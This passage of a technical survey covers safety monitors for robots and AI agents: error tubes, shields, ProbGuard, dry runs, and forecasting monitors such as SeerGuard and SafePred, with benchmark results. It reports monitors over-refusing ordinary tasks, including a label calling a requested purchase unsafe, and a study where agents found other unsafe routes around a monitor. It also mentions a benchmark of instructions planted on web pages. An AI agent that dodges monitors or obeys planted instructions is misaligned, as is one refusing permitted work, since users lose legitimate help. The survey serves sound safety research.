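If the forecast starts from the exact state, d₀ is 0, so d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e(1 + L) and d₃ ≤ e(1 + L + L²). After k steps, the bound is a geometric series:

dₖ ≤ e(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

This holds for any L other than 1. If L is 1, the bound is k·e. With e = 1 cm, L = 1.2 and k = 10, Lᵏ is about 6.19, so the bound is (6.19 − 1)/0.2, or about 26 cm. The table gives the bound in centimetres for other cases with e = 1 cm.

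| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

An error of d₀ in the initial state estimate also adds Lᵏ·d₀ to the bound after k steps. If the cart's sensor is off by 1 cm at the start and L is 1.2, the bound after ten steps rises by about 6 cm.

To stay safe despite these errors, the planner tightens its constraints. It requires the predicted distance to the shelf at step k to be at least the bound on dₖ, rather than just above zero. The bounds form a tube around the predicted path that contains the true path, so engineers call these tube methods. *Learning Economic Model Predictive Control via Clustering and Kernel-Based Lipschitz Regression* (2025) tightens a learned controller's constraints by the sum above.

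For the cart, suppose again that e is 1 cm and L is 1.2. Driving for one more step and then braking takes ten steps and ends 11 cm from the shelf. That is less than the 26 cm margin for ten steps, so the monitor now blocks an action it allowed before. Braking immediately takes nine steps and ends 29 cm from the shelf. That is more than the 21 cm margin for nine steps, so this plan is acceptable.

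Tightening also restores the argument that safety persists. After the first action, the cart may be up to e away from where the plan put it, which can shift the old plan by up to e·Lᵏ⁻¹ at step k. But step k has now become step k − 1, where the margin is smaller by the same amount. The old plan therefore still satisfies the constraints, provided the planner has tightened the terminal set in the same way.

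However, the margin can exceed the available space. With L at 1.2, a 20-step plan would need 187 cm of clearance, but the shelf is only 110 cm away. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) notes that this kind of growth can leave the planner with no valid plan.

The bound above assumes that nothing corrects the error during the plan, but a feedback controller that keeps pulling the system back toward the planned path can make errors shrink. For a two-wheeled balancing robot, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) uses a tube whose size follows the same recursion with 0.815 in place of L. However long the plan, that tube never grows beyond 5.4 times its size after one step. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a related method for the pendulum because they think Lipschitz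 margins could be "prohibitively large". Their terminal range at the end of the 20-step plan shrinks from 30 degrees on either side to about 19.

### Planning with a simpler model

A detailed physical model may be too slow to simulate many times a second. *Full-Order Safety for Nonlinear Reduced-Order MPC* (Pabon, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated soft robot whose full model has 9,768 state variables. The controller has 20 milliseconds to make each decision, so it plans with a reduced-order model that has two variables.

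On its own, the small model is dangerous. In one run, it predicted that the robot would clear a wall by 0.1 mm, while in the full simulation the robot went 13.4 mm into the wall. Their controller, CoRE-MPC, therefore tracks two error bounds alongside the forecast. The first, ρ₁, covers errors in the two variables themselves, which the controller can measure and correct at every update. The second, ρ₂, covers how far the robot's full state departs from the states the small model can represent, which the controller can't measure. Each error can feed the other:

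ρ̇₁ = μ₁·ρ₁ + γ₁·ρ₂ + b₁

ρ̇₂ = γ₂·ρ₁ + μ₂·ρ₂ + b₂

The μ terms are the rates at which each error grows or shrinks on its own, the γ terms are the coupling between the errors, and the b terms are the new error from the simplification and outside disturbances. The planner converts both bounds into a safety margin at the wall. The unmeasured error stays bounded only if it shrinks on its own faster than the coupling increases it. A similar condition determined whether the fiber defect was finite in the earlier two-variable system.

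With these margins, all 1,628 points of the simulated robot stayed clear of the wall, and the median planning time was under 1 millisecond. A robust controller that used the full model was too slow to run on the robot, so Pabon and colleagues measured the effects of simplification on two smaller systems, a chain of oscillators with 80 variables and a simple model of fluid flow. On these systems, CoRE-MPC was 13 to 61 times faster than full-model control, but the quantity it tries to minimize was 27 to 35% higher because of the extra caution.

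That seems a good trade-off, but the safety guarantee is stronger for the oscillator chain, which satisfies every assumption of the proof, than for the soft robot. The researchers fitted the soft robot's error bounds to recorded runs, so the bounds hold on the data they checked but could fail elsewhere.

The number of variables a planner needs can also change from moment to moment. In *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, Asadi and Sharma (2026) control a simulated system with 160 variables. Their controller checks the first step with the full model, then bounds later errors with the recursion above, using a growth factor of 1.215. It selects the smallest model that yields a plan with valid margins.

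One variable was enough for task performance throughout, but a controller that used only one, without safety margins, repeatedly crossed the safety limit. The safe controller used up to 32 variables near the limit and fewer afterwards. Adding variables sometimes raised the error bound before lowering it, so the controller has to test each number of variables separately. The proof assumes that the full model is exact and that the controller can measure all 160 variables.

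A better error bound can matter as much as a better model. Small models often keep only a system's slowest motions, so their errors depend on how quickly the inputs change. In *Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals*, Köhler, Scholz and Zeilinger (2025) accounted for this in their bounds, which were more than 10,000 times tighter than earlier ones on a 100-dimensional system of masses, springs and dampers. In *Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024), a hopping robot planned with a simple model and learned how large its tube, the error margin around the plan, had to be in each situation. On some of the same problems, a fixed-size tube left no valid plan or made the robot very cautious.

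### Where named quantities run out

Every method described so far needs a list of the variables that determine safety, an estimate of their current values, and a bound on the model's error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the filter needs fresh estimates, justified uncertainty bounds on those estimates, and a fallback for when the optimization fails.

Naming the variables helps even when the monitor can't measure one of them. Kim and colleagues call such a variable a known unknown. An engineer who knows that the weight of a bottle's contents matters can give it a range and require every plan to be safe across it. A learned latent state may not represent the weight at all, as in the rice task, and then the monitor can't account for uncertainty about it.

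Contact is difficult because it turns tiny differences into large ones. A gripper that just misses a cup could knock it over if its path shifted by 2 mm. Near the point of contact, L is so large that a tube based on it is useless. Some contacts are manageable because the robot chooses them. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a filter for walking robots, simulates the planned contact points over the horizon and searches for different ones if it predicts a violation.

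Liquids, food and soft bags pose another problem, because no short list of variables describes them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula.

Objects missing from the model are probably the most serious gap. A plan can be provably safe around every obstacle on the monitor's list, and the cart can still hit a glass door that the sensors missed. Bounding the error in the cart's predicted motion doesn't rule this out, because the collision can happen even when that prediction is perfect.

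### Robust planning in a learned latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends tube methods to systems whose state variables have not been specified. Its planner, SLS², encodes camera images as latent vectors and adds the recent changes in those vectors so that the state also captures motion. One network predicts the next latent state, and another scores whether a state violates the constraint.

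Conformal calibration supplies the error bounds that an engineer would otherwise have to derive. Another network estimates the shape of the prediction error for each state and action as an ellipsoid, and calibration on held-out data sets its size. Calibration also sets the threshold for the constraint score and defines the region of latent space that the data cover. The planner must stay within that region. It computes how the errors spread over the horizon under feedback and tightens the constraints accordingly.

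Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They allow each step a miss rate of δ/T, the same division that Ray suggests for agents that keep trying. The usual conformal assumption, that new cases resemble the calibration data, is hard to satisfy with a planner, which may favor actions that are rare in the data. Varied calibration runs and the limit on leaving the familiar region help, but they don't guarantee that the assumption holds. The proof also uses a linear approximation of how the system departs from the plan. It covers only the latent state, so if the encoder has dropped a hazard, the tube includes no margin for the fiber defect.

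The researchers tested SLS² on three simulated tasks, with 35 starting points and goals for each. In Reacher, a jointed arm had to keep one joint within a narrow range of angles. In Cube, an arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe.

| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
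| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraints without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The tubes accounted for most of the improvement on Cube and a substantial part of it on Rope. With them, SLS² both stayed safe and reached the goal in 94% of Cube runs and 89% of Rope runs. Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter, described earlier, was less safe on Rope than using no constraints. Its value function did not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, so this result may reflect how well that function was trained more than the method itself.

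These results are strong, but they all come from simulation. On real robot arms, Nath and colleagues tested only the planner without tubes. SLS² also takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, many times longer than the latent filters that check a single action.

Seo and Bajcsy instead ask what a worst case means in a latent space. With a physical model, an engineer can check whether a plan survives a gust of wind or a push of five newtons. A small change to a latent vector has no such physical meaning, and it may produce a vector that matches no possible scene. A filter designed for impossible scenes will refuse safe actions.

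The method starts from the spread of next states that the world model predicts and assumes that this spread reflects hidden factors, such as oil on a spatula. It lets the prediction shift by a limited amount, calculated with the same measure of difference used to train the model, and excludes states unlike any in the data. Conformal calibration sets the limits. The filter then learns to stay safe against the worst remaining shift. On a real robot arm, the method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

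Web agents have adopted the loop of proposing, predicting and scoring without the error bounds. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a loop model predictive control, and a better-trained world model raised its agent's success rate from 12.1% to 14.3%. But the loop has no safety constraint, no backup plan and no limit on how wrong the predicted page can be. It isn't clear what a safety margin would mean here, because a folder's link is open either to the team or to anyone, with no physical distance between the two settings for a monitor to maintain.

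## Predicting symbolic states with shields

A monitor can't apply a safety margin to a folder's sharing setting, but the setting has only a few possible values. When a state consists of facts like this, a monitor can check every state that might follow an action. Software can do most of this checking before the agent starts by computing a shield from a formal model. At run time, the shield only looks up which actions it may allow.

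### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from an abstraction of the environment and a safety requirement. The abstraction lists the observations that could follow each action. The requirement is a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". A program turns the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks what has happened so far and enters an error state when a step breaks the rule.

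Suppose a household robot's state has two predicates, "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". The kitchen door sometimes sticks from the outside, so an attempt to return may fail. The rule is that the robot must never spend two steps in a row outside the kitchen with the stove on. The automaton has to remember whether the robot has already spent one such step, and combining that memory with the predicates gives five states:

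| State | Actions and what may follow |
|---|---|
| A: stove off, in kitchen | wait → A; switch on → C; leave → B |
| B: stove off, outside | wait → B; return → A or B |
| C: stove on, in kitchen | wait → C; switch off → A; leave → D |
| D: stove on, outside for one step | wait → E; return → C or E |
| E: stove on, outside for two steps | rule broken |

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this combination as a game. The robot picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits, and the robot wins if it never reaches E. To solve the game, the software starts with every state except E and repeatedly removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the robot within the remaining set. It removes D because waiting there leads to E and returning might lead to E. A, B and C each still have a safe action, so the process stops and these three states form the winning region.

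The shield disables every action that might take the robot out of the winning region. Here, the only such action is "leave" in state C. The shield disables it because the robot might then be unable to get back in time, even though a single step outside with the stove on breaks no rule.

In the paper's example, a water tank holds 100 litres, the inflow adds up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres with no outflow.

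A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If the abstraction is correct, even a badly behaved agent can't break the rule, and it always has at least one allowed action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

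### Missing and extra transitions

Suppose the engineer forgets that the door can stick. In the model, the robot can always get from D back to C, so D joins the winning region and the shield lets the robot leave with the stove on. The first time the door sticks, the robot breaks the rule even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumes that the door never sticks.

In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, an observation that contradicts the abstraction counts as a permanent win for the shield, since the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. Every action is acceptable after that, so the shield would block nothing from then on. Engineers should therefore treat such an observation as an alarm and switch to a backup policy.

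An extra transition causes false refusals. Suppose a cautious engineer adds a transition in which the stove switches itself on at any time. B is now dangerous too, because the stove might come on while the robot is outside and the door might then stick. The calculation removes both B and D, so the robot can never leave the kitchen. If the real stove can't switch itself on, the refusals add no safety.

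A sound abstraction therefore has to include every transition the real system can make, even if it also includes some that the system can't. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that samples alone can't prove a transition is impossible. If a door never sticks in 1,000 attempts, the standard 95% interval they use still allows a sticking probability of up to 0.37%. To rule the transition out, an engineer has to know how the door works or assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability.

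### Choosing the variables

A coarse description groups several true states into one fiber. If any of those states can make a move, the abstraction has to include that move for the whole fiber, so coarseness alone creates extra transitions.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) shows how much a shield depends on the choice of variables. The method divides a continuous state space into a grid of cells and computes one verdict per cell and action. In the paper's simplest example, a point circles an obstacle forever at a constant distance. On a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical positions, a cell is marked unsafe if any point in it moves into an unsafe cell, and this spreads until the whole grid is unsafe. If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the center instead, no safe cell leads to an unsafe one, because the point's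 distance never changes.

The same idea made shields for three other systems much cheaper:

| System | New variables | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | angle, distance from center | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Ball that must keep bouncing | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle, adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

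Brorholt and colleagues matched the grids by eye, so the cell counts are only roughly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain the 800-fold difference for the ball. Energy works well because it stays constant while the ball is in free fall. But using only energy and height gives a shield that marks every cell unsafe, because they determine the ball's speed but not whether it is moving up or down.

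The 19-minute figure for the original ball shield comes from a method that samples the ball's motion. A method that covers every possible motion took 41 hours. Sampling can miss a transition, so the faster method gives a weaker guarantee.

### Accepting some risk

In many environments, every available action has some chance of leading to harm, so a shield that permits no risk has an empty winning region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead calculates how likely harm is after each action.

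Their main test is Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase a player who collects dots in a maze. The remaining dots affect the score but not the danger, so the researchers use a quotient model, which merges all states that differ only in their dots. For one maze, this reduces the number of states from 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². They estimate how the ghosts behave by observing them in small mazes.

Let r(a) be the chance that a ghost catches the player within ten steps after action a, if the player moves as safely as possible from then on. Let r\* be the lowest such value among the available actions. The shield allows a when

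δ·r(a) ≤ r\*

With δ at 0.5, the shield allows moves with up to twice the lowest achievable risk. The player therefore always has a move, but there is no fixed cap on the risk. The limit is 4% when the safest move has a 2% risk, and 80% when the safest move has a 40% risk. If a move with no risk exists, the shield blocks every move that has any.

The table shows how often a learning agent won during its first 300 games:

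| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. A longer horizon doesn't easily fix this, because errors in the ghost model accumulate and the long-run chance of getting caught is often 100% anyway. In a simulated warehouse, where forklifts can collide in narrow corridors, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

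r(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after action a, so it underestimates the danger if the agent takes an allowed risk at every step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-step problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models actions with random outcomes.) At each of the first two steps, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third step has an unavoidable 10% chance. Taking the risky action once brings the total to 19%, compared with 10% for choosing the safe action both times, so a shield with δ at 0.5 allows the risky action at both steps. An agent that takes it twice has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of disaster.

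A shield could limit the total risk instead, but Heck and colleagues prove that it would then have to interfere with some agents that stay within the limit. Suppose a coin flip sends a robot into the left or the right corridor, and each corridor has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The limit is a 50% chance of crashing. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one corridor crashes half the time, which is within the limit. A robot that would take it in both corridors always crashes. When the robot is in the left corridor, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the right one. Allowing both shortcuts lets the second robot exceed the limit, and blocking either one interferes with a robot that was within it.

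Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that stay within the limit but would exceed it if they allowed anything more. Their online version starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds the choices the agent tried, as long as the worst case stays within the limit. Adding them during an episode would void the guarantee.

In a power-management task with a 1% risk limit, a reward-seeking agent ran a 47.9% risk under a variant of the δ rule that adds a fixed allowance. The online shield held the risk to about 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77% allowed by a classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk. The difference was larger in a drone-delivery task with a 20% limit, where the online shield allowed 54% of choices and the classical shield allowed 21%.

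These guarantees require exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability with a range estimated from samples and require safety even at the worst values in the range. The agent starts with a budget, which is the maximum total probability of a violation it is allowed. At every step, it assigns a budget to each possible next state so that their probability-weighted average stays within the current budget, even in the worst case. Suppose the current budget is 10% and an action leads to state A or state B, each with a probability between 40% and 60%. The agent could assign 5% to A and 13% to B, because the average is highest when B has a probability of 60%, and it is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 13% = 9.8%.

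This also avoids the corridor problem. Before the coin flip, a robot that wants the left shortcut assigns a budget of 100% to the left corridor and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield can then block the right shortcut without guessing the robot's plans.

In simulated games and a media-streaming task, shields built on single best estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were limited. The robust shields met it, though with very few samples the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a shield. Each safety figure comes from 15 test runs, averaged over three random seeds, so small shortfalls could have gone unnoticed.

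### Learning the transitions of a language-model agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transitions between states from recorded runs, because no one can list in advance everything a language-model agent might do in a kitchen. In its main example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates describe the state: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time away has passed the limit.

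ProbGuard turns each recorded moment into a list of true-or-false values and counts how often one list follows another. The counts define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that experts consider possible. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting zero probability because no run included it. For example, if a state has three possible next states and none of its 27 recorded moves led to the unsafe one, the unsafe state still gets a probability of 1/30, or about 3%.

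The chain then gives the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a cooking agent leaves the kitchen 30% of the time and otherwise switches off the stove and finishes. Once away, it returns to cooking 60% of the time and exceeds the limit 40% of the time. Let c be the risk while cooking and w the risk while away. Then

c = 0.3·w

w = 0.4 + 0.6·c

The solution is w ≈ 0.49 and c ≈ 0.15, so the chance of staying safe is about 85% while cooking and 51% while away. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. It would intervene while the agent is still in the kitchen if θ were 0.9, but only after the agent has left if θ were 0.7.

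This forecast reflects what the agent usually does from its current state. It doesn't depend on the proposed action, so an agent about to switch off the stove gets the same score as one about to walk out. ProbGuard is therefore closer to an early-warning system than to a monitor that checks each action.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so it could reconsider.

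| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning at 0.9 did better than stopping at 0.5 on both measures. Stopping at 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but mainly because it stopped nearly every run.

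False alarms and late warnings weaken ProbGuard's driving results. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. The longest lead time, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where it also raised false alarms on 100% of safe drives. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5 and zero at θ = 0.3, where the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation, which is probably too late for many maneuvers.

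Wang, Poskitt and colleagues recorded only 30 runs for each task or scenario. They calculated that a statistical guarantee on the predicted probability would take at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, with some household tasks requiring up to 100,000. The checks are fast enough. With risks computed in advance, a household check takes less than 50 milliseconds, and a driving check takes about 100.

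### Who chooses the predicates

In ProbGuard, domain experts define the unsafe states, and the predicates come from that definition. The experts also rule out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. Each of the two domains took only 200 to 250 lines of code, but someone still has to anticipate each hazard.

If the missing predicate describes the harm, the monitor can't detect that harm. With the three stove predicates, a robot that has left a towel on a lit burner is in the same symbolic state as one that is cooking soup.

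A missing predicate can also hide a cause. Suppose an agent that leaves the kitchen exceeds the time limit on 70% of long errands and 10% of short ones. If the two types are equally common and no predicate records which type it is, the chain assigns a 40% risk to both. ProbGuard then raises an alarm for both when θ is 0.7 and for neither when θ is 0.5. More recordings would make the 40% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two types of errand. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate abstraction.

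A language model could write the predicates and rules from a plain-English policy, but the evidence for this is poor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Such translations usually have valid syntax, so a syntax checker won't find the errors. Newer models probably do better, but an expert should still read the result.

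Gaps in the rules matter more when an agent keeps looking for ways around a block. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest certainty rating.

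### Running the action instead of predicting it

Software can sometimes compute the next state by running the action where it does no harm. The simplest method is a dry run, in which a program lists the changes it would make without making them. The file-copying tool rsync can list the files it would delete, and Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, prints a plan of what it would create, change or destroy. A monitor can check such a list against its rules, but the list may be incomplete because some values don't exist until the real run (Terraform marks these as "known after apply").

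A database transaction can be more exact. It groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The monitor opens a transaction, runs the action inside it, reads the changed records, and then commits the changes or rolls them back. For the share-link click, it would read the new permission directly. The change it checks is the same one that takes effect if committed. If database rules trigger further changes within the transaction, the monitor can read those too.

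This requires access to the database, which an agent that clicks through another company's website doesn't have. An open transaction can also block other users from the same records, so this approach suits an automatic check that takes milliseconds better than a review by a person who may not be available right away.

The third option is a sandbox copy, such as a duplicate of a virtual machine or a company's test system. The monitor runs the action in the copy and compares the state before and after. In the equipment case from *World of Workflows*, a copy with the same workflows would show both the lowered clearance and the removed equipment. The monitor can also use a copy to forecast further ahead. After an agent changes the machine's Python version, for example, the monitor can start the package manager in the copy to check whether it still works.

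But the real system may change between the test and the run. If a colleague moves confidential drafts into a folder just after the monitor checks it, the verdict no longer applies. To guard against this, the monitor can record the version of everything the action depends on and test again if any of it has changed.

Knowing the exact next state also isn't enough to determine whether the agent can still avoid harm later. The monitor can check that by looking up whether the state is in a shield's winning region, which again depends on a model. In the stove example, running "leave" in a perfect copy of the kitchen would lead to state D, where nothing has gone wrong yet.

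All three methods fail when an action affects something outside the system. A rollback can't undo a sent email, a bank transfer or a request to another company's server. If the sandbox has a working internet connection, the test may send the email. Without one, engineers must replace outside services with stand-ins, whose replies are guesses. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, rejects a dry run that would call an outside service not declared safe for dry runs.

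The monitor can hold outgoing messages in a queue until it approves or blocks them. It has the exact text and recipient of each message, but it still has to predict what the recipient will do.

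## Predicting outcomes in natural language

Language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about how people and products behave, so they can make informed guesses about outcomes that no program can compute, such as how the recipient of an email will react. Several monitors from 2026 use that knowledge by having a model describe in words what a proposed action would lead to, then having the same model or another one judge whether that outcome is safe.

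### From a screen to a sentence

Suppose a phone agent is about to tap a switch labeled "Install external source applications". The monitor gives a vision-language model the screenshot, the tap's coordinates and usually the task. The model writes its forecast one word at a time, based on this input and the words it has already written. In a training example from *SeerGuard*, the correct forecast is that the settings page stays open with the switch turned on, and the correct verdict is "unsafe" because the phone could then install unvetted apps.

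SeerGuard's model outputs a single response with four parts: a summary of the current screen, the predicted consequence, an explanation of the risk, and the verdict. The verdict comes last, so the forecast can influence it. But the model still has the screenshot at that point, so it could produce the verdict without using the forecast. Researchers have to test separately whether the forecast affects the verdict.

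Natural-language forecasts of an action's outcome come from the web agents of 2024. A web page can contain thousands of elements, and a click often changes only a few of them, so WMA trained its model to describe what would change instead of reproducing the whole next page. WebDreamer used a language model to score how much each described result would help the task. The safety monitors of 2026 also describe the predicted result, but they judge it for harm instead of how much it helps the task.

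### Function over appearance

*SeerGuard* argues that safety usually depends on what an action does, not on what the next screen looks like. Let z be the functional change, such as "the payment goes through". A model that predicts the next screen has to do two things:

p(next screen | screen, action) = Σ p(next screen | z, screen) · p(z | screen, action)

The sum runs over the possible changes z. The second factor predicts the change, and the first renders it in pixels. SeerGuard replaces the rendering step with p(sentence | z), which takes much less compute. The argument about compute is sound, but sentences may not be more accurate than images. The replacement also doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong z, as it easily could for the share-link click.

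SeerGuard checks for danger in two stages. Before the agent starts, it screens the user's instruction and refuses requests that are plainly harmful. After that, it forecasts and judges every action, and it ends the task if it judges one unsafe. The same model does both jobs. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, trained on 148,000 examples:

- 59,000 general requests in text, labeled safe or unsafe
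- 33,000 phone screens with an action, its result and a safety label
- 8,000 written descriptions of safe and risky actions in popular apps
- 48,000 yes-or-no questions about the next screen

Some of the labels are questionable. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent clicks the checkout button. The label is "unsafe" because the payment is supposedly unauthorized, even though the user asked for the purchase. Training on such examples may teach the monitor to refuse ordinary tasks.

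The main test is MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. The safety-utility score is 0.8 times the share of high-risk tasks refused plus 0.2 times the share of low-risk tasks completed. The risk-cost score is 0.8 times the share of high-risk tasks completed plus 0.2 times the share of low-risk tasks refused. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, SeerGuard raised the safety-utility score from 0.191 to 0.596 and lowered the risk-cost score from 0.347 to 0.135.

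The paper also reports both scores with other weights, which makes it possible to solve for the four underlying rates:

| Monitor | High-risk refused | High-risk completed | Low-risk completed | Low-risk refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| Instruction screening only | 21% | 38% | 41% | 3% |
| Action check only | 57% | 13% | 22% | 17% |
| Both stages | 66% | 13% | 34% | 17% |
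| Both stages, without the extra training | 62% | 14% | 29% | 29% |

The rates don't add up to 100% because the agent sometimes fails at a task without refusing it.

More capable agents lost more useful work with SeerGuard. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 37% to 13% on high-risk tasks, but it also fell from 92% to 65% on low-risk tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 46% to 16% on high-risk tasks and from 93% to 69% on low-risk ones. The paper calls the loss of usability minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

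### Screening, checking and forecasting

Most of SeerGuard's protection comes from the action check, which alone raised refusals of high-risk tasks by 44 points. Screening alone raised them by 7. Screening has little to catch on this benchmark because few of the instructions are dangerous. When the researchers sorted the 150 high-risk tasks by hand, only 14 had a dangerous instruction, such as texting someone a death threat. The other 136 had harmless instructions, such as checking the latest post in a photo app, and became dangerous only during the task.

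Low-risk completions were 22% with the action check alone and 34% with screening added. Screening can only refuse tasks, so it can't have caused the increase. The difference is probably chance variation between runs, so smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

No version of the experiment keeps the action check and drops the forecast, so the 44 points could come mostly from a trained model checking the screen and the proposed action. A test on 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe, gives some indirect evidence on whether forecasting helps. Training a model only to predict phone screens lowered its F1 score for recognizing unsafe runs from 0.667 to 0.594. SeerGuard's model, which also had safety training, scored 0.723, although it flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Zhao and colleagues found that giving forecasts a larger role doesn't steadily improve safety.

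### Forecasts tied to policies

SafePred, the monitor introduced at the start, writes a more detailed forecast. The short-term part describes what will appear, disappear or change on the screen. The long-term part covers whether the action helps the task, is reversible, and will block later steps. The model then lists the policies the outcome would violate. A language model compiles these policies by extracting rules from a safety document and merging duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the task.

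SafePred was tested on desktop tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP, in which attackers plant instructions on web pages. The agent was GPT-4o, now an old model. HarmonyGuard, the strongest baseline on WASP, checks actions against policies without forecasting their outcomes.

| Monitor | OS-Harm, followed policies | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, followed policies | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
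| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred's advantage probably comes more from the advice it gives the agent after a refusal than from better detection. When both monitors labeled individual steps in recorded WASP runs, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. In one run, the agent kept clicking "Edit bookmark" without making progress. SafePred gave the click a risk score of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, and suggested opening the bookmark manager instead. The click was harmless but violated the rule that actions must serve the task. This rule can raise completion rates, but it also means a high risk score may indicate only wasted effort.

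The evidence on long-term risk is limited. Chen and colleagues classify 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and the agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a monitor. With SafePred, it followed them in all 44. Results elsewhere in the paper imply that the agent completed 11 of these tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a monitor. The 35% completion rate that the paper gives for these tasks is the rate for the whole benchmark. Removing the long-term part of the forecast returned both policy compliance and task completion to about their levels without a monitor.

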